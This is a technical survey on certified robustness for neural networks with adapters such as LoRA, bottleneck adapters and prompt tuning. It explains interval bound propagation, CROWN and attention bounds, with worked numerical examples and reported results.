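# Certified robustness bounds for neural network adapters and their practical scale limits

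## What a robustness certificate states and what an adapter is

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that proves how a trained neural network behaves when someone changes its input. It grew out of a security problem. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces that problem to two groups of researchers who independently found that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can switch a network's answer, even when a person cannot see the change. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within stated limits.

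Instead of training a network for each task, developers now often take a large pre-trained one, leave its weights unchanged (the "frozen model"), and train a small module on top of it, called an adapter. For certified robustness, the practical questions are what anyone can prove about a network adapted this way, and how large the network can be before the proofs become useless or require too much computation.

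### Perturbation sets, radii and loose bounds

Every certificate starts from a perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input that the proof must cover. For a photograph, this might be every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. A classifier f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set. When a single number determines the size of the set, the certified radius is the largest size for which a given method can prove that f is robust at x.

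Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, define two properties of such a radius R. It is sound if no input within distance R changes the answer, and complete if any larger radius would include at least one input that does. A certificate must be sound but need not be complete, and completeness is usually out of reach for deep networks. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), so the worst-case running time of every known exact algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The survey *SoK* (2020) also reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee certification of even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

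Practical methods therefore compute bounds that are sound but loose, meaning well above the true worst case. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Its network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and predicts class 1 when the score of class 2 minus the score of class 1 is below zero. The true maximum of that difference is −0.3, so the network is robust over the whole square of inputs. Interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the layers, gives an upper bound of 0.6. This bound is correct, but it is above zero, so it does not certify that the network is robust. Failure to certify an input is therefore not evidence that the input is vulnerable. A bound so loose that it excludes no outcome is called vacuous.

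Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies at a given radius. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and a method certifies 620 of those 900 at radius 0.5. The certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is then 62%, and the ordinary accuracy is 90%.

That definition needs the word "correctly" because a certificate on its own concerns only stability. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, because the proof only bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model assigns to another class. They describe a classifier that assigns every input to the same class, always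 with 75% of the vote, which would be certified everywhere but useless. Known labels reveal this problem on a benchmark, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

### Attacks limit robustness from above, certificates from below

The true distance from an input to the nearest one that changes the network's answer is called r*. An attack is a search for an input that changes the answer, usually by following the network's gradients. If an attack succeeds at distance 2, r* is at most 2, and if a certificate holds at radius 0.6, r* is at least 0.6. Stronger attacks and tighter certificates can narrow the gap between these bounds.

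A failed attack does not establish a lower limit on r*, because a stronger attack may still succeed. Many defences have withstood known attacks and then fallen to better-tuned ones. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that the same problem affects the filters that guard chatbots, because red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system, establishes only that the attacks they tried did not work. The bracket also applies to whole test sets, where, according to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), results under attack overestimate true robustness and certified accuracy underestimates it.

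*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) measures the gap between the certified radius and the radius at which an attack succeeds, using 100 samples from a task with rotated handwritten digits. For 18 of them, the attack found nothing within its search limit. For the other 82, the radius at which the attack succeeded averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. The measurement cannot show how much of this gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack. In two of the 82 cases, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, which a sound bound rules out, so there is good reason to run attacks against certified models as well.

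### The linear classifier, where the bound is exact

One kind of model needs no approximation. A linear classifier with two classes computes w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and answers according to the sign. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from an input to the boundary has a simple formula, the margin divided by the norm of the weights:

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

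With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and the norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so R = 8/5 = 1.6. No change to the input shorter than 1.6 can flip the answer. The radius cannot be larger, because moving the input a distance of 1.6 straight towards the boundary, to (2.04, −0.28), brings the score to exactly zero.

Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 80 and the norm to 50, so the radius is still 1.6. The margin alone therefore doesn't determine the radius. We also need to know how steeply the score can change, which is hard to bound for a deep network. With more than two classes, the same formula applies to the difference between the winning class's weights and those of each rival, and the radius is the smallest result.

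Even then, rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. Jin and colleagues searched for class-changing inputs that fall within the computed radius only because of this error. When they also measured the length of the change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they found such inputs in more than half of their trials on random linear classifiers and in up to 15% on a neural network for handwritten digits. Their remedy is to carry a lower and an upper limit through the arithmetic, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The errors are often tiny, but a certificate covers every input in the set, so a single exception invalidates it.

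### Balls of vectors and sets of sentences

For images and other continuous data, the perturbation set is normally a ball around the input. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε holds every point whose straight-line distance from the input is at most ε. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube holding every point whose coordinates each differ from the input's by at most ε. The choice between them matters more as the number of dimensions grows. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for the internal vectors of a language model, each corner of an ℓ∞ ball lies √4096 = 64 times ε from the centre, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.01. The effect is smaller in the linear example, where the divisor for ℓ∞ changes is |3| + |4| = 7 and the radius drops from 1.6 to about 1.14.

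Text has no such natural ball. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, its embedding. An attacker edits the text itself by swapping a word for a synonym, inserting a token or deleting one. The set of possible altered texts is finite but enormous. A 20-word sentence with five permitted synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to check one by one. Insertions and deletions also change the length of the sequence, so the original and its altered version are not points in the same space.

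Certifying a ball around the embedding instead lets the methods for images apply directly. However, almost no point in this ball is the embedding of a sentence, so the proof has to cover vectors that nobody could send. The ball may also exclude rewordings an attacker would use and include sentences with a different meaning.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how little real text the regions around embeddings can contain. They trained small classifiers to recognise two kinds of message, questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and requests for medical advice, and drew a cube around the embedding of each known example. They generated thousands of variants by altering characters and words, and counted how many fell into any cube. With cubes that reached 0.005 in each direction, a verifier proved 88.67% of the cubes safe for the machine-identity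 questions and 97.86% for the medical ones. Those cubes held 1.95% of the machine-identity variants and 0.09% of the medical ones (ten sentences out of 11,209). Cubes ten times as wide held 38% and 28% of the variants, but the verifier could prove none of the machine-identity cubes safe and only 5% of the medical ones. A high certification rate over embeddings therefore means little without a measure of how much real text the certified regions contain.

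### Adapters and their size

*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses the word "adapter" in its broad sense, for a family of methods that train a small set of parameters and keep the pre-trained ones fixed. The broad sense suits certification because a proof depends on which computation the finished model performs.

The original design for language models is the bottleneck adapter of Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. It sits inside a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, which alternates attention layers (they mix information between tokens) with feed-forward layers (they process each token separately). The adapter takes a vector h of length d, projects it down to a short vector of length m, applies a nonlinear function σ, projects back up and adds the result to h:

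h + W_up σ(W_down h + b_down) + b_up

Including the constants b, the module has 2md + d + m parameters. The projections start near zero, so at first the module changes almost nothing. Houlsby and colleagues averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full retraining on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, the adapter method trained a number of parameters equal to 3.6% of the model's total.

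LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves out the nonlinear function. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, add a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

For a W₀ with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the frozen model. After training, a developer can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and store the result as a single matrix, so the adapter adds no time when the model runs.

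*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes prompt tuning, which places a few trainable vectors P before the embedded input X. The model's layers stay frozen and take [P; X] as input. The number of trainable parameters is the number of added vectors times their dimension.

According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), LoRA trains r(d_in + d_out) parameters for each matrix, where r is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 parameters, or 0.39% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries.

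| What the developer trains | Trainable parameters at width 4,096 | How often the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix | 16,777,216 | for each matrix |
| Bottleneck adapter, m = 8 | 69,640 | for each inserted module |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | for each adapted matrix |
| Prompt tuning, 5 vectors | 20,480 | once, at the input |

Training fewer weights does not reduce the work of certification in the same way, because a changed input passes through the frozen weights as well as the adapter's. A proof about the finished model therefore has to account for all 16.8 million entries of that matrix, and for every other layer. The adapter's form does affect the work. After merging, LoRA leaves an ordinary linear layer of the same shape, whereas a bottleneck adapter adds a nonlinear step that the proof must also bound. A tuned prompt stays constant when an attacker changes the input, but the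 attention layers mix it with vectors that do change.

### Three questions about an adapted model

"Is the adapted model robust?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one is not an answer to the others.

Most readers will assume that a certificate shows whether a changed input can alter the answer of the whole adapted model. Fu and Wang (2024) address this question for image classifiers in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*. They use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote. They train LoRA, bottleneck adapters or prompts on noisy images so that the frozen model classifies more of these copies correctly. The proof uses only the votes and treats the model as a black box, without bounding what the adapter computes. Methods such as interval bounds can produce similar-looking certificates, but they work differently because they bound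 the adapter's computation.

Some proofs address whether a changed hidden vector can alter the output of one component. They start partway through the network, from the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Kezins and colleagues study the last layer of a guardrail classifier, a model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless so that the harmful ones can be blocked. They ask whether this layer flags every vector in a box around the vectors of known harmful prompts. Proofs of this kind can be exact and take very little compute. They apply to prompts only if a second proof, covering the entire transformer, shows that every prompt of interest produces a vector inside the box.

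A certificate can also bound how far a change in the adapter's weights or training data can change the model's output. The input stays fixed, and the perturbation set consists of altered versions of B and A, or of training sets in which someone has replaced, say, ten examples. Cullen and colleagues note that attackers can use much the same techniques at training time as at test time, to spoil what a model learns or to plant hidden behaviour in it, but that most work on certificates concerns test-time changes. An adapter narrows the problem because W₀ is fixed. For a given x, LoRA shifts the output of its layer by exactly (α/r)BAx, so a limit on the size of BA also limits that shift. A certificate against changed inputs does not protect against a swapped adapter, because the swap produces a different model to which the old proof does not apply.

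## Interval bounds through an adapter

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of any method for bounding an adapter's own output. It works through the network one layer at a time, so it needs only one rule for each kind of layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules in the form that later papers use.

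### The rules for one layer

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Suppose the inputs have intervals with centres μ and radii r, so that each input lies between μ − r and μ + r. The output intervals then have

centre = Wμ + b

radius = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. In the worst case every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest, so a weight of −3 widens the output as much as a weight of 3. Take the output 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The centres are 1 and 0 and both radii are 1, so the output has centre 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 and radius 2 + 3 = 5, which gives the interval [−2, 8].

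For a monotone activation function, one that never falls as its input rises, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. For example, ReLU turns [−2, 8] into [0, 8]. This rule is unsound for GELU, which is common in transformers but is not monotone. On the interval [−1, 0], GELU's end values are about −0.159 and 0, but it reaches its minimum of about −0.170 near −0.75, so a bound from the ends alone would exclude the minimum.

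Both rules are exact for any single neuron in a single layer. The bounds become loose when layers follow one another, because IBP keeps one interval per neuron and discards every relation between neurons. If two neurons always carry the same value, their box still contains points where one is at its maximum and the other at its minimum, and the next layer's bound must cover those points too. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) uses Moore's 1979 term, the "wrapping effect", to describe how each layer wraps the true set of values in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. IBP is fast, however, because an affine layer needs two matrix multiplications and a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

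### A bottleneck adapter with a residual connection

The smallest possible bottleneck adapter has one input x, one hidden unit, a down-projection of 1, an up-projection of −1 and no constants. It adds its result to x, so the output is

h = x − ReLU(x)

Let x range over [−1, 1]. When x is positive, the two terms cancel, so h is 0. When x is negative, the ReLU is 0, so h equals x. The true range of h is therefore [−1, 0].

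IBP bounds each branch separately. The direct branch has the interval [−1, 1] and the ReLU branch has [0, 1]. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower limit of −1 − 1 = −2 and an upper limit of 1 − 0 = 1, so IBP returns [−2, 1], which is three times as wide as the true interval. Reaching the lower limit would require x = −1 and ReLU(x) = 1 at the same time, which is impossible because both branches receive the same x.

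Cutting the input range into pieces and bounding each one separately tightens the result. With 20 pieces of width 0.1, the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.1 and the lower limit becomes exact. But cutting each of 4,096 inputs into 20 pieces would produce 20⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes. Rewriting x − ReLU(x) as −ReLU(−x) also works here, because x then appears only once and IBP bounds the expression exactly. An adapter with thousands of trained weights rarely simplifies like this. Linear bounds are a more general solution, because they keep x as a variable in both branches so that it can cancel.

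For any residual adapter, IBP adds the radius of the adapter's branch to the radius of the direct branch, so the output radius can never be smaller than the input radius. In the example, the adapter halves the width of the true range from 2 to 1, while the width of the IBP interval grows from 2 to 3. IBP on this form of the computation therefore cannot show that an adapter makes a network less sensitive, even when it does.

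How much the adapter adds depends on its weights. With ReLU, the output radius is at most

r + |W_up||W_down|r

For an adapter of width 4,096 with eight hidden units, where every weight has size 0.001 and every input has the same radius, the extra term is 8 × 4,096 × 0.001² ≈ 0.033 times the input radius. If every weight has size 0.01, the extra term can reach 3.3 times the input radius. An adapter that starts near zero therefore barely widens the interval at first, but the interval can widen quickly during training.

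### A LoRA adapter and the case for merging

Much of this looseness is easy to avoid because LoRA has no activation function between its two matrices. Let W₀ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, B the column (1, −1) and A the row (1, 1), and set the scaling constant α/r to 1. Every input lies within ε of zero.

If IBP bounds the branches separately, A produces x₁ + x₂, which has radius 2ε. B passes this value to both outputs, with a minus sign for the second, so the adapter contributes a radius of 2ε to each. The frozen branch adds ε to each, so both output radii are 3ε.

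Merging the matrices first gives

W₀ + BA = [2 1; −1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The sizes of the entries add up to 3 in the first row and 1 in the second, so the radii are 3ε and ε. Separate bounding made the second interval three times too wide. That output is x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = −x₁, so x₂ has no effect on it, but this is visible only after the addition.

Mao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any stack of linear layers. The smallest possible box comes from multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, while IBP takes the absolute values before multiplying. For LoRA, with s = α/r taken as positive, the comparison is

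|W₀ + sBA| ≤ |W₀| + s|B||A|

for every entry. Merging can therefore never loosen the bound, and it tightens it wherever terms of opposite sign meet. In the example this happens only in the addition to W₀. From rank 2 upwards, terms can also cancel inside the product BA.

The possible gain from merging increases with the rank. Mao and colleagues analyse a random projection from a large number of dimensions down to k and back up, which has the same two-matrix shape as BA. On average, IBP multiplies the radius by about 0.64k, whereas the factor for the best box grows only with the square root of k. The two factors are about 5.1 and 2.2 at k = 8, and about 41 and 6.4 at k = 64. These numbers only roughly indicate how much a merge could tighten the bound, because a trained adapter is not a random projection and a real layer also includes W₀.

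The practical rule is to combine all linear operations before computing any interval. This applies even if the developer runs the adapter as a separate branch, because the merged and unmerged forms compute the same function, apart from rounding. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, forming BA takes about 134 million multiplications, as many as bounding that layer for four inputs. A finished model needs the merge only once, but certified training must repeat it at every step because B and A keep changing.

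Gowal and colleagues apply the same idea at the end of a classifier. A certificate depends only on the difference between two class scores, so they fold that subtraction into the last linear layer. Suppose the scores are x₁ + x₂ and x₁, where x₁ and x₂ each have radius ε. Subtracting the scores' separate intervals gives a radius of 3ε, but the difference is x₂, which has radius ε. They report that this step improved certified accuracy slightly but consistently. In a bottleneck adapter, the activation function prevents a full merge, but the up-projection can still be combined with a linear layer that directly follows it.

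### Certified training with IBP

On an ordinary network of any depth, IBP usually proves very little. It became useful when researchers put the bound into the training loss, an approach called certified training. Gowal and colleagues build a worst-case set of scores for each training example, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. The loss is a weighted sum:

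L = κ · L_fit + (1 − κ) · L_spec

L_fit is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered input, and L_spec is the same loss on the worst-case scores. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3.5 and its two rivals 0 and 1.5, with intervals of [2, 5], [−1, 1] and [0, 3]. The worst-case scores are then 2, 1 and 3, and IBP cannot certify the example because the second rival's score exceeds the correct class's. The ordinary loss is 0.15 and the worst-case loss is 1.41, so when κ is one half the total is 0.78, most of it from the worst-case loss.

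Training on the full radius from the start works badly, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ordinary training (κ = 1, ε = 0), then slowly lower κ to one half and raise ε to its target. The target may exceed the radius they test later.

Minimising this loss makes the network less sensitive, but it also moves the weights towards values for which IBP happens to be accurate. The small residual adapter shows how. Replace its up-projection of −1 with a trainable weight v, so that h = x + v · ReLU(x), and keep x between −1 and 1:

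| Weight v | True width of h | Width of the IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

A loss that penalises wide IBP intervals pushes v from −1 towards 0. The bound improves from 3 to 2 and becomes exact, but the function becomes more sensitive. In a full network, L_fit and the other weights also affect v, but the interval loss still pushes it towards 0. Some of the accuracy lost in certified training comes from giving up useful cancellations like this one.

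Mao and colleagues measure the effect by tightness, which is the width of the smallest possible box divided by the width of the IBP box. It is 1/3 in the first row of the table and 1 in the last. They prove that, under certain conditions, IBP training raises tightness in networks of linear layers, and they observe the same in ReLU networks. They also show that perfect tightness, where IBP is exact, restricts the weights. If two matrices multiply to give a d by d matrix with no zeros and IBP is exact on the product, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the result can be chosen freely. At a width of 4,096, that is 8,191 signs out of 16.8 million.

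The 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues surprised the field because more precise bounds had seemed necessary. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 from 80.68% to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they raised it from 21.78% to 32.04% at radius 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a pixel). These figures came from a slow solver that can search exhaustively. IBP alone gave 91.79% and 31.56% on the same networks, so after training the crude bound certified almost as many images as the solver. The gap was larger for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

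IBP was also fast. For their smallest MNIST network, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a competing certified method. This speed allowed them to train a network with 8 million parameters on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, the network reached a certified accuracy of 6.13%. Random guessing gives 0.1%, so the bound was not vacuous, but the network classified only 16% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51% for the same design after ordinary training.

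### The first language models with IBP certificates

Two groups presented work applying IBP to text at the same conference in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text at once. Each word has up to eight permitted substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours in a word-vector space that separates antonyms. At test time, a language model filters out substitutes that don't make sense. Under these rules, half of the film reviews in IMDB, their main dataset, have at least about 10³¹ versions.

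To start IBP, they drew the smallest box around the vectors of all permitted words at each position. They first passed the frozen, pre-trained word vectors through a trainable linear layer with a ReLU, and drew the boxes around its outputs, so the layer's output for each permitted word was computed exactly. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. The layer resembles an adapter on a frozen embedding, although they also trained the rest of the network.

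Their networks were small. For IMDB they used a model that averages word vectors, a convolutional network (which looks at short runs of neighbouring words) and an LSTM (which reads a text word by word while updating an internal state). They also tested a model with attention on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Attention multiplies two uncertain quantities, so they added a rule that multiplies all four pairs of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest products. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. They also bound softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If two scores each lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The two upper limits sum to 1.46, so the intervals allow combinations of weights that don't sum to 1.

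The best IBP-trained network for IMDB, a convolutional one, kept 75.0% accuracy against a genetic attack, which searches for errors by repeatedly mutating and combining altered reviews. IBP certified 74.2%, so the true robust accuracy on the 1,000 test reviews lies between those two figures. After ordinary training, accuracy under the same attack was 8%, and after training with randomly altered reviews (data augmentation) it was 35%. The abstract in the online conference record for Jia and colleagues' paper gives 12% and 41% instead, but the paper's text and results table give 8% and 35%. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

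Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead limit the attacker to at most δ substitutions, which are either synonyms or typing errors that replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. A box around each position would needlessly include texts in which every symbol has changed, so they start with the vectors of all sentences that differ from the original by one substitution and stretch each difference by a factor of δ. A sentence with δ changes at different positions is exactly the average of δ of these stretched points, so the region spanned by them and the original covers every permitted sentence. They evaluate the first layer at each point, take the lowest and highest results as its intervals, and use ordinary IBP for the remaining layers.

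This saves a great deal of computation. In SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, one sentence had 206 versions with one typing error and 1,436,026 with up to three. Huang and colleagues could still check all of them in many cases, which gave them the true robust accuracy for shallow convolutional networks:

| Task and permitted changes | Measure of robustness | Ordinary accuracy, normal → IBP training | Robust accuracy, normal → IBP training |
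|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, any number of words (Jia and colleagues) | IBP certificate | 89% → 81% | 0.1% → 74.2% |
| SNLI, any number of words in one sentence (Jia and colleagues) | IBP certificate | 83% → 79% | 2.3% → 72.7% |
| SST, three letters (Huang and colleagues) | exhaustive check | 79.8% → 74.2% | 10.3% → 73.1% |
| SST, three words (Huang and colleagues) | exhaustive check | 84.8% → 81.7% | 69.8% → 76.5% |
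| AG News, two letters (Huang and colleagues) | exhaustive check | 89.5% → 87.6% | 65.1% → 87.1% |

The exhaustive check also showed that testing against an attack can overstate robustness. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples, reached 74.9% accuracy on SST against the letter attack used in training. Accuracy fell to 25.8% when every permitted typing error was checked, including those the attack had missed. The gain from IBP training was much smaller for synonyms, where the sets of alternatives are smaller and ordinary training already did fairly well.

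### From pure IBP to partial IBP

IBP is still used, though seldom in its original form. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Training now relies on it less strongly, however. SABR, for example, propagates only a small box around a point that an attack has found, and IBP-R trains mainly on attacked examples and uses IBP bounds as a mild penalty. Neither training loss is a proven upper bound any more, so a separate, more precise verifier has to prove robustness after training.

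Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 with the same four-layer design, taking the IBP-R accuracies from earlier work:

| Training method | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Full IBP training is excessive at this radius, since networks with far looser IBP bounds are both more accurate and easier to certify with a better verifier. The order changes at 8/255, where SABR and IBP certify about 31% with tightness above 0.9, while IBP-R certifies 27.9%. The larger the perturbation set, the more a network seems to need weights that suit the bound.

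For text, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) later used input intervals to bound the derivatives of a recurrent network's internal state. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the curvature, the rate at which those derivatives change, and train the network to keep both small. They report up to 23.4% better certified accuracy under word substitution than earlier methods.

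All of these results depend on training the network to keep the bound tight. Cullen and colleagues list the need for a special training loss as a restriction of interval methods and related linear methods, and Huang and colleagues found IBP very loose on networks without such training. This is a serious obstacle for adapters because the surrounding model usually had ordinary training and only the adapter's few weights can still change, whereas Gowal, Jia and Huang and their colleagues could adjust every layer above the input or the word vectors.

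## Linear bounds and the attention layers around an adapter

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input, so terms that two branches share can cancel. The standard method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It applies to any trained network, including one whose frozen part had only ordinary training. But in a language model, the proof must also cover the attention layers around the adapter, which are much harder to bound than a ReLU.

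### Lines in place of the ReLU

CROWN encloses each nonlinear function between two lines. When a ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at l and u, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and needs no enclosure.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. Affine layers need only a matrix multiplication. The substitution continues until the expression depends only on the network's input.

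For the small residual adapter h = x − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the true range is [−1, 0] and IBP gave [−2, 1]. The upper line of the ReLU is (x + 1)/2. Because the ReLU has a minus sign, this line gives the lower bound on h:

h ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1

With the slope α = 1, the lower line of the ReLU is x, and the upper bound on h is

h ≤ x − x = 0

CROWN therefore recovers the exact range. With α = 0, the lower line is 0, which is equally valid, but the bound becomes h ≤ x and the upper limit rises to 1.

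With many inputs, the last step is the same as for a linear classifier. If the upper bound is w·x + b and the inputs lie within ε of x₀, its largest possible value is w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖. The norm ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries for an ℓ∞ ball and the Euclidean length of w for an ℓ2 ball.

For a full bottleneck adapter, the coefficients of the input are the rows of

I + W_up D W_down

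where I is the identity matrix from the direct branch and the diagonal matrix D holds the slope of the line chosen for each hidden unit. (The choice can differ from one output to the next.) The two branches add up before CROWN takes the norm, so, unlike with IBP, an adapter that makes the network less sensitive can also make the bound smaller. The same holds for LoRA. Writing s for its scaling constant, to keep α for slopes, the coefficients of W₀ and sBA add up during the substitution, so CROWN gives the same bound whether or not the developer has merged the matrices.

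CROWN needs more computation than IBP to achieve this precision. It needs the limits l and u of every ReLU before it can draw the lines, and it computes them with a separate backward pass for each layer.

### Choosing the slopes

A common rule is to pick the lower line that leaves the smallest area between it and the upper line. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the rule as using slope 0 when the interval extends further below zero than above, and slope 1 in the opposite case. On [−1, 1] both areas equal 1, so the rule does not determine the slope, although only one slope gives the exact range of h. On [−1, 0.5] the rule gives slope 0 and an upper limit of 0.5 for h, whereas slope 1 would give the true limit of 0. The area measures the fit at a single neuron and does not account for the direct branch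 that the neuron's output later joins.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, treats the slopes as variables and optimises the final bound. It computes the bound, finds its gradient with respect to every slope, adjusts the slopes and repeats. In the example the upper limit is 1 − α. Starting from α = 0.5, the gradient pushes α upwards until it reaches 1 and the limit reaches 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and still leave a valid certificate.

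### What attention adds

An attention head multiplies each token's vector z by three matrices to produce a query q = W_Q z, a key k = W_K z and a value v = W_V z. For the token at position i, it computes a score for every position j that this token may read:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, which another matrix W_O maps back to the model's width.

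In a feed-forward network, a changed input only ever meets fixed weights. In attention, two changing quantities multiply each other twice: the query with the key, and then the attention weight with the value. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) with the first verification method for transformers. Shi's group bounded a product xy by a plane. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

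xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The right-hand side is linear, so the backward substitution can continue through it. Starting from the upper limits instead gives another valid plane:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y

The planes touch the surface xy along different edges. When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the lower-corner plane is −x − y − 1 and the upper-corner plane is x + y − 1. On average each lies 1 below the surface. Which one gives the better bound depends on the rest of the network:

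| Quantity to bound from below | True minimum | Lower-corner plane | Upper-corner plane | Average of the planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| xy + x + y | −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |

Shi and colleagues used the lower-corner plane for every lower bound and a similarly fixed plane for upper bounds. These planes have the smallest average error of any plane, but Huang, Wei and colleagues point out that a certificate depends on the error at the worst-case input.

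Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes instead. A zonotope represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables, and each nonlinear step adds a new noise variable for its error. Shared variables can cancel, much as x does in CROWN. The usual zonotope encloses a ReLU between parallel lines. For the small adapter, these lines are x/2 and (x + 1)/2, which give the range [−1, 0.5]. This range is tighter than IBP's but looser than CROWN's with the better slope. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues, the zonotope method did not certify more than backward substitution with Shi's planes, but it was notably more efficient.

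### Adjustable planes

Two groups later made the choice of plane adjustable. Huang, Wei and colleagues mix the lower-corner and upper-corner planes in proportions that gradient descent can tune, for both the query–key and weight–value products. Any mix of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the optimiser can search for the mix that gives the best final certificate.

They also tried the tangent planes of a curved bound whose average error is two thirds of the plane's. On the square above, the curve is (x + y)²/2 − 1, and its tangent with slope a is a(x + y) − 1 − a²/2. A mix of the two corner planes with the same slope is a(x + y) − 1, which is higher and therefore tighter. This may be why the tangent version sometimes did worse than Shi's fixed planes. On a one-layer model for film reviews, its average certified ℓ1 radius was 2.62, compared with 2.86 for the fixed planes.

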